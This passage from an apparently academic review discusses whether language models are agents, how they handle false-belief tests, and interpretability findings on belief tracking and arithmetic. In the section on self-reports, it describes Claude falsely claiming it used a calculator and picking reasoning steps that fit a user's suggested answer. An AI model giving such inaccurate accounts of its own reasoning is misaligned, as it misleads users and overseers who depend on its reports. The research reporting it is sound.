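A company could give an agent system a bank account, make it pay for its own computing time, and switch it off when the money ran out. The system would then have to act in certain ways to keep running. An enactivist might reply that the company imposed this condition and could remove it at any time. The company could also restart the system from its stored files, she might add, while a starved bacterium can't be revived. But tardigrades, tiny animals that can dry out and revive years later, don't seem less capable of action because of this. The ability to be restarted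 may matter more to whether something is alive than to whether it acts.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, don't require an agent to be alive or conscious, and they don't consider self-regulation enough for agency. A single-celled organism regulates itself, but they think its reactions depend on what kind of organism it is, not on anything it has learned as an individual. They therefore don't count a bacterium as an agent, although the enactive account uses it as the model agent.

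### A threshold without life

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil agree with Symons and Abumusab that the usual philosophical conditions for agency are modelled too closely on adult humans. But they want to keep a threshold for agency, because calling something an agent changes how we treat it. We rely on machines but trust agents, and we give people responsibilities that we wouldn't give a machine without safeguards.

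They define agents as systems that things can be "up to". For example, it can be up to a cat whether it scratches the sofa, but not whether it sheds hair. Three factors always influence what is up to an agent: its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can interact with its surroundings, which can grow as it learns), and its external environment. These factors influence the agent's actions and goals, which in turn change the factors.

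An agent can also develop new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. A capuchin monkey looking for food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and may then start trying to crack open whatever it finds. Someone who knows capuchins can predict only roughly how this one will behave, because its behaviour also depends on its own past.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that the language models of 2024 fell short of this threshold. Chatbots learned from their users to some extent, but developers decided what they should learn and how. Even models connected to tools were prepared for particular jobs and stood in for the people who did them. These models were types of system rather than individuals whose own pasts shaped their behavior.

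Two experimental systems from 2023 each had part of what was missing. Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a simulated town called Smallville with characters controlled by ChatGPT. Each character started with a paragraph describing its personality, work and relationships. The software recorded what a character did and encountered, and retrieved the relevant records before the character acted again. A few times each simulated day, the model also drew general conclusions, such as "I like music", from recent records. When the researchers prompted a character called Isabella to organise a Valentine's party, she invited nine others, and three of them invited more. Those who accepted changed their plans for the day.

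Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think one could argue that these characters were genuine agents inside Smallville. But the characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or made up details. The town was also a closed world, and its designers had decided in advance what effects any action could have.

Coscientist, built by Daniil Boiko and colleagues, connected GPT-4 to automated equipment in a real laboratory, a web search tool, a reader for technical documents and a program for running code. When asked to perform a well-known chemical reaction, it could look up the conditions, calculate the quantities, learn to operate a heater-shaker and run the experiment. But it had only these four tools, and it lost its memory after each experiment. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil proposed combining its tools with Smallville's memory and letting the system write new tools. They saw a first step towards this in Voyager,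 a program that plays the video game Minecraft and builds new skills out of old ones.

A coding agent that keeps notes between sessions and saves scripts for later use plausibly meets two proposed conditions for agency that earlier chat models failed. The notes give it a history it can consult, the scripts extend what it can do, and it works on files that real people use. It is less clear whether its goals qualify. It sets itself subgoals, such as finding the cause of a bug, but these usually end with the task, whereas a capuchin can stay interested in cracking things open after it has eaten.

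It is also unclear whose history the notes record. If an engineer copies them into a second system with the same network, both systems will carry on as though they had done the earlier work. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil need a way to say which system is the individual with that past. Barandiaran and Almendros's first condition was meant to settle what the individual is, so Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil may need something like it.

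Continued training would change a system more than memory or tools would, because the system's activity could then alter its weights. Neural networks trained on new tasks tend to lose old skills, so a network that kept learning from what it did might keep only the tendencies it continued to use. These would resemble the self-sustaining habits that enactivists describe. But if developers decide when the network trains and which of its actions to reward, an enactivist can still say that the norms belong to the developers.

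### Models as cultural technologies

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that language models are cultural and social technologies rather than autonomous agents. Farrell explains the idea in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, a post on his blog Programmable Mutter. Like writing, print and libraries, language models let people pass on what others have found out. Lederman and Mahowald used a similar comparison to explain why a model's words have meaning, while Gopnik and her colleagues use it to explain where a model's knowledge comes from. Children discover causes by trying things and seeing what happens, but a model is trained on text written by people who have already done so.

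Farrell and Shalizi also compare models with markets and bureaucracies, which reduce large amounts of detail to something people can use. A price, for instance, summarizes information about supply and demand that no buyer could gather alone. On this view, the agents are the people who made the culture and the people who now draw on it.

Unlike the enactive argument, this one includes a claim about what models can do. Gopnik and her colleagues expect models to be poor at discovering things because they don't learn through direct contact with the physical world, so evidence about performance can count against their view. Coscientist ran real experiments, though this didn't change its weights. Developers also train models to program by rewarding code that works, so the models learn from whether their code works and not only from what they have read. These cases suggest that models can do more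 than pass on what people already know. They don't show that models are agents, since a telescope can also reveal something new without being an agent.

Programmable Mutter also describes a possible reason why models seem like agents. The anthropologist Scott Atran argued that human minds evolved to detect other agents quickly, and so tend to see faces in clouds and gods behind lightning. Speech is an especially strong cue, because until recently nearly all of it came from people. This would explain why people see an agent in a chatbot even if there isn't one. But people would also see an agent if there were one, so this tendency doesn't show whether a chatbot is an agent.

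### Agency as something people attribute

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that people attribute agency to one another, and that the attribution can vary with the observer and the situation. They think it is a mistake to look for agency inside a system, and that it makes no sense to say models are gaining agency, as though it were a quantity. They criticize Symons and Abumusab, who allow for degrees and kinds of agency, for still treating it as something an individual has.

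Timaite and Castelle take their account of agency from the linguistic anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe it along two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, design it to achieve something and anticipate how others will react. Accountability depends on other people, who may praise or blame someone for what she does, and recognise her rights and duties. Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six included control and design, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any part of accountability.

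Some critics worry that companies can use the word "agent" to shift blame for harm from themselves to their products. After a crash like the one Symons and Abumusab discuss, people may already disagree about whether the driver or the manufacturer is responsible. Calling the car an agent adds a third party to blame, even though the car can't pay damages.

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that convention settles whether a system is an agent, and Atran's example of the gods supports them. People who heard an angry god in the thunder attributed agency to it, and they were wrong. If agency were only a matter of attribution, it is hard to see how they could have been wrong. Timaite and Castelle could answer that they want to explain how people decide whom to hold accountable. But that explanation wouldn't show that there is no fact, beyond those decisions, about which systems act.

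They also can't say that a company is simply mistaken to call its chatbot an agent if most people come to agree, but they can say that regulators should resist the practice because it lets the company avoid responsibility.

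## Whether models track other people's beliefs as humans do

Someone who denies that language models are agents can still accept that they predict correctly where Maxi will look. Since 2023, researchers have tried to find out how models do this, first by giving them stories and later also by changing their internal computations.

### The early dispute

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language. For the version he published in 2024, a research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. Each task had a story about someone with a false belief, three similar stories in which she doesn't have one, and reversed versions of all four. A model solved a task only if it got all eight stories right, so it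 couldn't succeed by always answering that people look where they left things. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, which is about what six-year-old children manage, according to Keller and Eisenmann.

Tomer Ullman had answered Kosinski's first version within weeks by making small changes to stories of this kind. In one story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If the bag is opaque, she will think it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she would believe it was full of chocolate. He argued that failures like this should count for more than a high average score.

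In 2024, Natalie Shapira and colleagues used six tasks to test whether language models have theory of mind or only appear to. The models showed some of the ability but lost it easily when the questions were designed to mislead them. The researchers concluded that the models relied on shallow rules of thumb.

In the same year, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on tests of false beliefs, irony and hints, but did badly on faux pas. In a typical faux pas story, a visitor tells her friend that the curtains in her new flat are horrible, unaware that the friend has just bought them. Asked whether the visitor knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that it couldn't tell from the story. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, it chose correctly. It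 had apparently drawn the inference but was too cautious to commit to it.

Another model, LLaMA2, beat the human participants on the faux pas test. But its success proved illusory when Strachan and colleagues varied how likely the speaker was to know the relevant facts. LLaMA2 seemed to have a general bias towards saying people don't know things, which gives the right answer in every faux pas story. The same bias would produce a high score on false-belief stories, so such a score is weak evidence that a model tracks beliefs unless the model does as well on stories where the character knows the truth.

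### Which failures persist

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested whether reasoning models do better, using GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. All four answered every question correctly on stories with the same plot as Maxi's. On harder versions, which ask what one character thinks another believes, only Grok-3-mini made mistakes. In 2023, most models had scored below children aged seven to ten on the same tests.

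Stories with Maxi's plot are common online, so the researchers also wrote new ones based on Ullman's alterations. Claude scored 10 out of 14 on the new items with its reasoning switched on and 7 with it switched off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude said he would believe the box contained shoes, but it corrected itself when asked why.

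Every model still failed two of Ullman's alterations. One made the container transparent, and only GPT-5 got as much as half marks on it. The other changed "in" to "on", so that Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu can see the flower when he comes back into the room, but Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest.

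One explanation is that Claude recognised a familiar plot and gave the familiar answer. De Haan and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the models can't picture the scene and so don't notice what is in plain view. Research by Pi and colleagues, which Keller and Eisenmann describe, supports this second explanation for the transparent bag. When the experimenters spelled out what transparency implied, models corrected many of their mistakes. This suggests that the mistakes come partly from what models know about bags rather than from how they reason about beliefs, and concluding that they can't track beliefs at all would be auxiliary oversight. Still, to predict what people do in ordinary rooms, a model needs to recognise without being told that a flower on a suitcase is visible.

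De Haan and colleagues used only two items for each alteration and report no human scores on them. Some people might also say that Adu would go to the chest first. The researchers tested models available by the end of 2025, so later ones may have overcome these problems.

Results they collected from another research group point to a different weakness. On a reworded set of object-moving stories, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview got 100 per cent right when the character had a false belief but only 36 per cent when she had a true one. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, got 38.5 per cent right on false beliefs and 80.5 per cent on true ones. A program that assumed everyone was always mistaken would score 100 per cent on false beliefs and 0 on true ones. On these stories, then, some reasoning models seem to owe part of their success with false beliefs to a tendency to assume that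 characters are mistaken, much as LLaMA2 tended to assume they were ignorant.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that training models to reason makes them more reliable at finding answers they could already find, but doesn't give them a new kind of social reasoning. The comparison of Claude with and without reasoning is consistent with this conclusion but can't establish it, because Claude has had the same extra training even when reasoning is switched off.

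### How the ability develops in training

Psychologists learn about children's abilities partly from the order in which those abilities appear. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used this approach to study two families of models, Olmo 2 and Pythia, whose developers have published versions saved at many points during training.

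The researchers used 192 short passages. In one, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and while he is away Marta moves the wine to the fridge. The passage ends either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The researchers then compared the probabilities the model gave to "garage" and "fridge". In other versions, David watches Marta move the wine.

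The Pythia models, which were trained on far less text, stayed at chance whatever their size, as did the smallest Olmo model. The two larger Olmo models improved late in training, after processing far more text than anyone encounters in a lifetime. Even then, they predicted David's false belief above chance only if the passage ended with "thinks". With the other ending, they tended to predict that he would go to the fridge. The largest model, which has 13 billion weights, did better with this second ending after further training as an assistant.

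But "thinks" also made the models more likely to say "garage" when David had watched the wine being moved. English speakers often say "he thinks it's in the garage" when they suspect he is wrong, so a model could learn to treat the word as a sign of error. Rivière and colleagues confirmed that something like this was happening by asking about Marta, who moved the wine herself and so can't be mistaken about where it is. When a passage ended with "Marta thinks", the largest model still favoured the garage.

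They also checked whether the models knew the plain facts of the story. The largest model learned to say where the wine was at the start and at the end before it learned to predict David's search, as you would expect if predicting a search depends on following events. But it never learned to say who had put the wine in the garage, and kept naming Marta. David expects to find the wine there because he left it there, so a model that gets this wrong but predicts his search correctly can't be working out his belief from what he did.

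### Playing against an opponent

Models can also be tested in games, where they face an opponent instead of commenting on people in a story. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 251 people and 2,099 separate runs of language models play two games against computer opponents. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while the computer, as the employer, chooses whether to inspect. The player does well by predicting the employer's choices, while the employer tries to predict the player's.

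GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points a round, not significantly different from what people earned. Three other models scored much lower. They improved when prompted to predict the employer's next choice before every move, and GPT-4.1 rose from 18.5 points to 27.8. But better play didn't always come from better prediction. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 14.2 to 22.4 points even though its predictions were less accurate than chance. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking also tended to earn more, so Gemini may have gained partly by becoming less repetitive.

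The researchers then fitted mathematical models to the choices. One assumes that the player learns only which actions have brought rewards, another that the player also tracks what the opponent tends to do, and a third that the player also considers how their own moves affect what the opponent will expect. The third fitted people's choices best. In the other game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned depending on how sophisticated its opponent was, and beat the human players.

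Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that identical choices need not reflect the same process. Hu, Sosa and Ullman distinguish matching behaviour from matching computation, and the games test only behaviour. A better test of behaviour would also give people the altered stories and check whether models make the mistakes that people make. Researchers have to examine the network's internal workings to find out whether the computation matches.

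### Inside one story

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account so far of how a network answers a question about belief. The researchers wrote simple stories with two characters. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

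According to this account, the network first labels each character, object and drink by its order. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first drink, while Carla, the cup and coffee are each second. The labels are patterns in a small part of each word's vector, and they stay the same if the names and drinks change.

The network then uses an operation that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. It keeps one copy of a label beside a piece of information in the story and puts another copy at the place where it will later use that information. Attention, the operation that moves information between words, matches the two copies and retrieves the information, much as a cloakroom attendant finds a coat by matching the two halves of a ticket.

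Answering the question about Carla takes two lookbacks. When the network processes "coffee", it stores the labels "second character", "second object" and "second drink" in that word's vector. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the network copies their labels to the colon just before the answer. In the binding lookback, it matches these labels with the ones stored at "coffee" and fetches "second drink". In the answer lookback, it finds the word labeled "second drink" and fetches "coffee".

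A network processes the story before the question, when nothing yet indicates which facts the answer will require. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is why it learns such a roundabout method, storing each fact where it can retrieve it later.

To test the account, the researchers used a second story, in which Carla first fills her cup with tea and Bob then fills his bottle with something else. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model outputs "coffee" for the first story and "tea" for the second. The researchers then ran the first story again but replaced the vector at the final colon with the one from the second story. If that vector already contained the answer, the model should output "tea". If it contained only the label "first drink", the model should retrieve the first drink in the first story and output "beer".

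The model said "beer", which is the wrong answer in both stories. The account predicts exactly this answer, and it is hard to see why a network that was matching surface patterns would produce it. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the model gave this answer when the researchers made the swap anywhere between layers 34 and 52. When they made it after layer 56, the model said "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories they tried. The network therefore replaces the label with the word somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

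Another swap tested the binding step. The researchers reversed the story's two sentences, so that Carla and her coffee came first. They then replaced the vectors for "beer" and "coffee" in the original story with the vectors for the same words in the reversed one. The words hadn't changed, but "beer" now carried the labels that had belonged to "coffee". Doing this between layers 33 and 38 made the model answer that Carla believed her cup contained beer.

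So far neither character has seen what the other did. If the model is asked what Carla believes is in Bob's bottle, the correct answer is "unknown", unless the story adds that Carla can observe Bob's actions. When the story includes such a sentence, the model appears to create another label that records who can see whom. A visibility lookback matches a copy of this label in that sentence with a copy in the question and retrieves information about Bob, so the model can infer that Carla knows about the beer.

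The researchers took a story in which Carla can't see Bob and replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a story in which she can. The answer changed from "unknown" to the drink if they replaced the activity at the visibility sentence between layers 10 and 23, or at the words of the question after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only if they replaced both. This is as expected if the network was comparing information from the two places in those layers, because changing only one would create a mismatch.

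Prakash and colleagues also analysed Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. They chose models that could do the task. Llama-3-70B answered 95 per cent of questions correctly without visibility sentences and 92 per cent with them, while the 8-billion-weight version answered 35 and 9 per cent correctly. The 80 pairs of stories were limited to ones that the model answered correctly, so the experiments don't explain its mistakes.

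The task was also easier than Maxi's in two ways. First, the prompt included the rule that characters form beliefs only about what they do or can observe, which children have to work out for themselves. Second, no character in the restaurant ever holds a false belief. Bob and Carla each fill a different container and nobody tampers with either, so each of them either knows what is in a container or has no idea. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, a more varied set of stories that does include false beliefs, but they worked out its individual steps on the Bob and Carla stories.

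### Reading and switching off belief-related activity

Other researchers have looked for representations of beliefs in a network's activity without trying to trace every step. In 2024 Wentao Zhu and colleagues trained simple probes that could decode what a character believed from a model's activations, separately from what was true in the story. When they shifted the activations in the directions the probes had found, the model's scores on theory-of-mind questions changed considerably. Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues found that such representations were sensitive to the wording of the prompt, even when the new wording should have helped. They also improved a model's answers by steering its activations without training a probe.

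These results show that the network contains belief-related information and that changing its activity affects the answers, but they are less informative about how the model reaches those answers. An intervention that raises the score on false-belief stories might change what the network represents about one character, or it might only make the model more inclined to answer that people are mistaken. The restaurant experiments are more informative because they tested an advance prediction of a particular wrong answer.

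If models have a general mechanism for reasoning about minds, it should also help with tasks that never mention beliefs, such as working out what a speaker means beyond the literal meaning of the words (pragmatic reasoning). In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of 48 models on theory-of-mind and pragmatic tasks and found a moderate correlation of 0.68. A model's theory-of-mind score also predicted its pragmatic score better than its general language ability did.

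The researchers then borrowed a method from brain imaging. They gave 20 models stories about minds and similar stories without them. In one story about minds, Mia moves Tom's keys while he is out running. In one of the other stories, a bus company changes its timetable but old printed copies are still in circulation. The old copies are out of date, like Tom's belief about where his keys are, but they aren't beliefs. The researchers picked out the units that responded differently to the two kinds of story, at most 1 per cent of each network, and set them to zero.

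Switching off the selected units worsened both theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning, with no clear decline in basic language skills. But much of the damage wasn't specific to those units. On the study's statistical scale, switching them off lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25, only 0.06 more than switching off an equal number of units that hadn't responded differently. Pragmatic reasoning fell by 0.30, which was 0.07 more than with the comparison units. Units selected with stories about irony and deceit should have mattered most for pragmatic reasoning, but they didn't have the predicted effect.

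Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive. They also found that switching off the selected units harmed entity tracking (keeping track of which object is where) about as much as it harmed the social tasks. This agrees with the restaurant experiments, because ordering labels aren't specific to beliefs. Other researchers had already found them in models that were only keeping track of things in a text. The shared part of the two social abilities may therefore be a way of keeping track of who goes with what.

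### How people do it

Butterfill and Apperly's idea of minimal mindreading is part of a larger theory that people have two systems for tracking what others believe. Minimal mindreading is fast and effortless but limited. The other system is slower and can handle any belief, but it requires attention and memory, and children acquire it at around four. The theory was meant to explain two findings that seem to conflict. In an experiment published in 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon found that 15-month-old infants looked longer when someone with a false belief searched in the right place, as though this surprised them. Yet three-year-olds usually give the wrong answer when asked where Maxi will look.

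Psychologists dispute each part of this account. Several laboratories have failed to replicate the results with infants. Adults are slower to say how many dots they can see on a wall if a cartoon figure in the room can see a different number, which seems to show that they register its viewpoint without trying. But Cecilia Heyes has argued that the figure may just direct their attention, as an arrow would. Other psychologists accept the findings but think that a single system could produce them.

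Brain studies show more clearly where people process others' beliefs than how they do it. Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher reported in 2003 that the temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ears, was more active when people read about false beliefs than when they read about out-of-date photographs. Liane Young and colleagues later disrupted activity there with magnetic pulses, which made people give less weight to what someone had believed when judging whether her action was wrong. This is a causal intervention, but a much less precise one than swapping a single vector in a model. Neighbouring or overlapping tissue also responds when people shift their attention, and scientists disagree about how much the two processes have in common. Understanding pragmatic language seems to rely on the same network of brain areas as reasoning about false beliefs.

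Psychologists also question what the tests measure in people. Paul Bloom and Tim German argued in 2000 that children need other abilities besides theory of mind to pass a false-belief task, and that the task tests only part of theory of mind. Rivière and colleagues cite later work in which people's scores on theory-of-mind tests correlated only weakly with one another and with social behaviour. Some researchers doubt that "theory of mind" names a single ability. Tsvilodub and her co-authors point out that people may often use less demanding rules of thumb instead of reasoning explicitly about minds. If so, relying on such rules doesn't by itself distinguish models from people.

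### Labels, lookbacks and minds

The method in the restaurant stories is systematic. The same labels and lookbacks work for any of the 103 names, 21 objects and 23 contents the researchers put into a story, and the answer depends on who did what and who could see it. The method therefore meets the criterion from the Clever Hans case, that an answer should depend on what makes it right, and the further requirement that the same parts work across many stories. Block's lookup machine has no such method. But a network can contain a systematic method and still give an answer determined by something else. The word "thinks" determined the answer in Olmo, and a familiar plot may have done so in Claude. Nobody has yet traced what happens to the lookbacks in a story like Adu's, where models go wrong.

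There is much less reason to call the method human. Nobody has an account of human belief tracking detailed enough to compare with it step by step. Research on reading suggests a difference, because people soon forget the exact words of a story and remember the situation it described, while a network can access every earlier word as long as the text is in its input. The mistakes also differ, since people seldom need to be told that someone can see into a transparent bag, as models sometimes do. At a coarser level, people and models seem alike, because in both, tracking beliefs and understanding pragmatic language appear to share some machinery. But Tsvilodub and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that models are organised like brains, partly because nobody has tested their new stories on people in a brain scanner.

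The network labels Carla by her order in the story, and this label only identifies her. Whether the network represents her mind depends on what it attaches to the label and how it uses that information. It attaches a link between a person, an object and the object's contents. This is close to what Butterfill and Apperly think a minimal mindreader has, a record of where someone last encountered a thing. Through the visibility lookback, the network can also give Carla such a link when she watches Bob. By that modest standard, the network represents part of what Carla knows.

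A sceptic can reply that the link between Carla, the cup and coffee only records what she did. The network might use the same link to answer what Carla poured, in which case the link wouldn't represent a belief. Researchers could check this by comparing what the network does when asked what Carla poured and when asked what she believes. They could also have Bob secretly replace Carla's coffee with tea, so that the network needs one link for what she believes and another for what is in the cup. Or they could have Carla want tea while believing that she has coffee. Someone who understands minds distinguishes her belief from her desire, because the two lead her to do different things. A network that stored both simply as drinks associated with Carla would be keeping track of her without representing what she believes.

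## Whether models reason and understand concepts as humans do

A model's method is easier to compare with a person's in arithmetic than in belief tracking, because people can write down at least one of the methods they use for arithmetic. At school, children learn to add 36 and 59 in columns, carrying 1 from the ones to the tens. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this sum and found that it uses a different method.

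### Two routes to 95

A network's individual units are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* describes a "replacement model", in which parts of the network are replaced by more readable components trained to imitate them. The researchers called these components' units features, and graphed how they influenced one another in producing a particular answer. Because the graph describes the replacement model, not Claude, they also suppressed or swapped features and checked whether Claude's answer changed as the graph predicted.

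For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer: features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and favours answers ending in 5. Together, the routes point to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

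Like most adults, Claude has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers. But it seems to find the tens by estimating, rather than by carrying as a child does when adding in columns.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They also traced how Claude had computed the sum in that conversation, and found the same features as before. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed its method of adding during training without anyone describing that method to it.

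The last-digit feature is also active in texts that contain no written sum. One is a table of astronomical measurements. A measurement starts at minute 6 and the previous ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number, the end time, should be about 45. Another is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for which Claude has to supply the year. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 and 9" with one for "9 and 9", Claude's answer changed to 1998, as you would expect if the feature supplies the last digit.

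Claude can also use a sum as an intermediate step, as when it answers "(4 + 5) * 3" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 normally push it towards outputting "9", but when a multiplication follows, they also contribute to the next step. A machine that had only memorised the answers to written sums could not do this. The last-digit route does well by the standard of generality that Millière and Rathkopf propose, because the same parts are used in many contexts.

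### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied arithmetic in four other models, including two versions of Llama 3. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Each number was small enough to be a single token, which in the smaller Llama model meant numbers up to 1,000. A lookup table for addition within that range would need about half a million entries.

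To find which components mattered for the model's answers, the researchers replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different sum, and measured how much this moved the model towards the other sum's answer. The components they identified in the smaller Llama accounted for 96 per cent of its performance. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, accounted for most of these components' contribution to the answer.

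Many of these neurons followed recognisable rules. One responded to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of every number in that range. Others responded when a number was even, or fell within a certain range. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each slightly raised the probability of 158, and together they made it the most probable answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work in parallel, in no particular order.

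The researchers tested the idea by switching off all the neurons for one rule. Accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 per cent, and it fell less on other sums. Several rules support each answer, so the remaining ones were often enough to get it right. When the researchers switched off neurons from every rule that applied to a particular sum, accuracy fell much further.

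The model's mistakes fit the same account. Nikankin and colleagues found that, on average, more rules applied to the sums it got wrong than to those it got right, which counts against the explanation that it errs when too few rules apply. But together, the rules for the sums it got wrong gave the correct answer slightly less support. A child who forgets to carry makes a mistake at an identifiable step, whereas the model's mistake comes from the combined effect of many rules.

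The rules also built up gradually during training. The researchers found them in the earliest saved version of Pythia that could do arithmetic well, and no other method seemed to come before them. By contrast, the small network that learned clock arithmetic first memorised its examples and then formed a general procedure.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these models neither memorise sums nor follow a robust algorithm. This puts the models between the two cases that Millière and Rathkopf use to explain competence, a table and a general procedure. The rules cover sums the models have never seen but, unlike carrying, don't guarantee the right answer. A person who can carry can also add numbers of any length, whereas a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a sum in the millions.

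Two features of the research limit how widely this applies. The researchers looked for rules that people would recognise, so they may have missed others. The models also read a number such as 226 as one token, so they don't receive the separate digits needed for the column addition taught in school. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to that method.

Comparing models only with the school method of adding in columns would be a mistake, because adults often don't use it either. Psychologists have found that adults doing mental arithmetic mix remembered facts with shortcuts. Someone adding 36 and 59, for example, may well add 60 to 36 and take away 1. The clearer difference is that a person who loses confidence in a shortcut can go back to adding in columns. A model may be able to do this too if it writes out its working, but then the method is carried out over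 the whole chain of written steps, not in a single pass through the network.

### What a model reports about its own method

Claude's account of carrying the 1 did not describe what it had just done, but its written reasoning is sometimes accurate. The Anthropic researchers compared three cases. In the first, Claude needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it computed the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph suggested that it was guessing. In the third, the user had suggested an answer to the cosine problem, and Claude chose steps that would lead to that answer.

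People also misreport how they reach decisions. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers were asked to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. A model's false self-report is therefore poor evidence that its method is unlike ours. Because asking the model won't settle what its method is, researchers have to look inside the network, as Anthropic's did.

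### When the right answer is an improbable one

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a model trained to predict text has to favour probable words, and that this would affect it even on tasks with a single correct answer, where probability should be irrelevant. They compared this to back pain in people, whose spines evolved in animals that walked on four legs.

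One of their tasks was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded one message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the researchers encoded the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Decoding by hand works the same way for both shifts, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text.

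GPT-4 also had trouble when the method was familiar but the answer was an unlikely piece of text. The table gives some of its scores, including those for counting letters, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* also discusses.

| Task | Easier version | Accuracy | Harder version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | Answer is 30 | 97% | Answer is 29 | 17% |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer is a likely sentence | 97% | Answer is an unlikely sequence | 53% |
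| Decoding a shift cipher | Answer is a likely sentence | 51% | Answer is an unlikely sequence | 13% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Common variant | 42% | Rare variant | 23% |

Probability would probably affect people's performance too. Someone decoding a message can guess the end of a familiar phrase, and is more likely to notice a mistake if the result makes no sense. But it is hard to imagine a person who counts 30 letters almost perfectly and nearly always fails with 29, because counting one at a time isn't harder when the total is a less common number. GPT-4's score therefore suggests that it wasn't counting this way. McCoy and colleagues conclude that researchers should study models as a distinct type of system, and not only with tests designed for people.

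OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, a year later. McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave it some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. For example, it was almost perfect at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But when it decoded ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable.

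The difference between common and rare tasks had shrunk, but it reappeared on harder problems. o1-preview sorted ordinary lists about equally well into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. When every word began with "i" and it had to compare later letters, it did substantially better with alphabetical order. It also wrote a longer hidden chain of thought for some rare tasks that it got right than for the common versions. On acronyms, it scored 100 per cent on the common version and 99.9 per cent on the rare one, but used far more tokens on the rare one.

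McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model still writes its reasoning one token at a time, so it may slip towards probable text at any step. It may also favour lines of reasoning that end in probable answers, because these look more plausible.

Clear instructions can reduce the problem in models without this training. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports a way of generating prompts that spell out a strategy for a task. These prompts helped most with the rarer shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. However, with a shift of 10, they helped Llama 3.1 but made GPT-4o worse. If a reminder about the end of the alphabet is enough to correct an answer, the model probably could carry out the steps but didn't choose them reliably.

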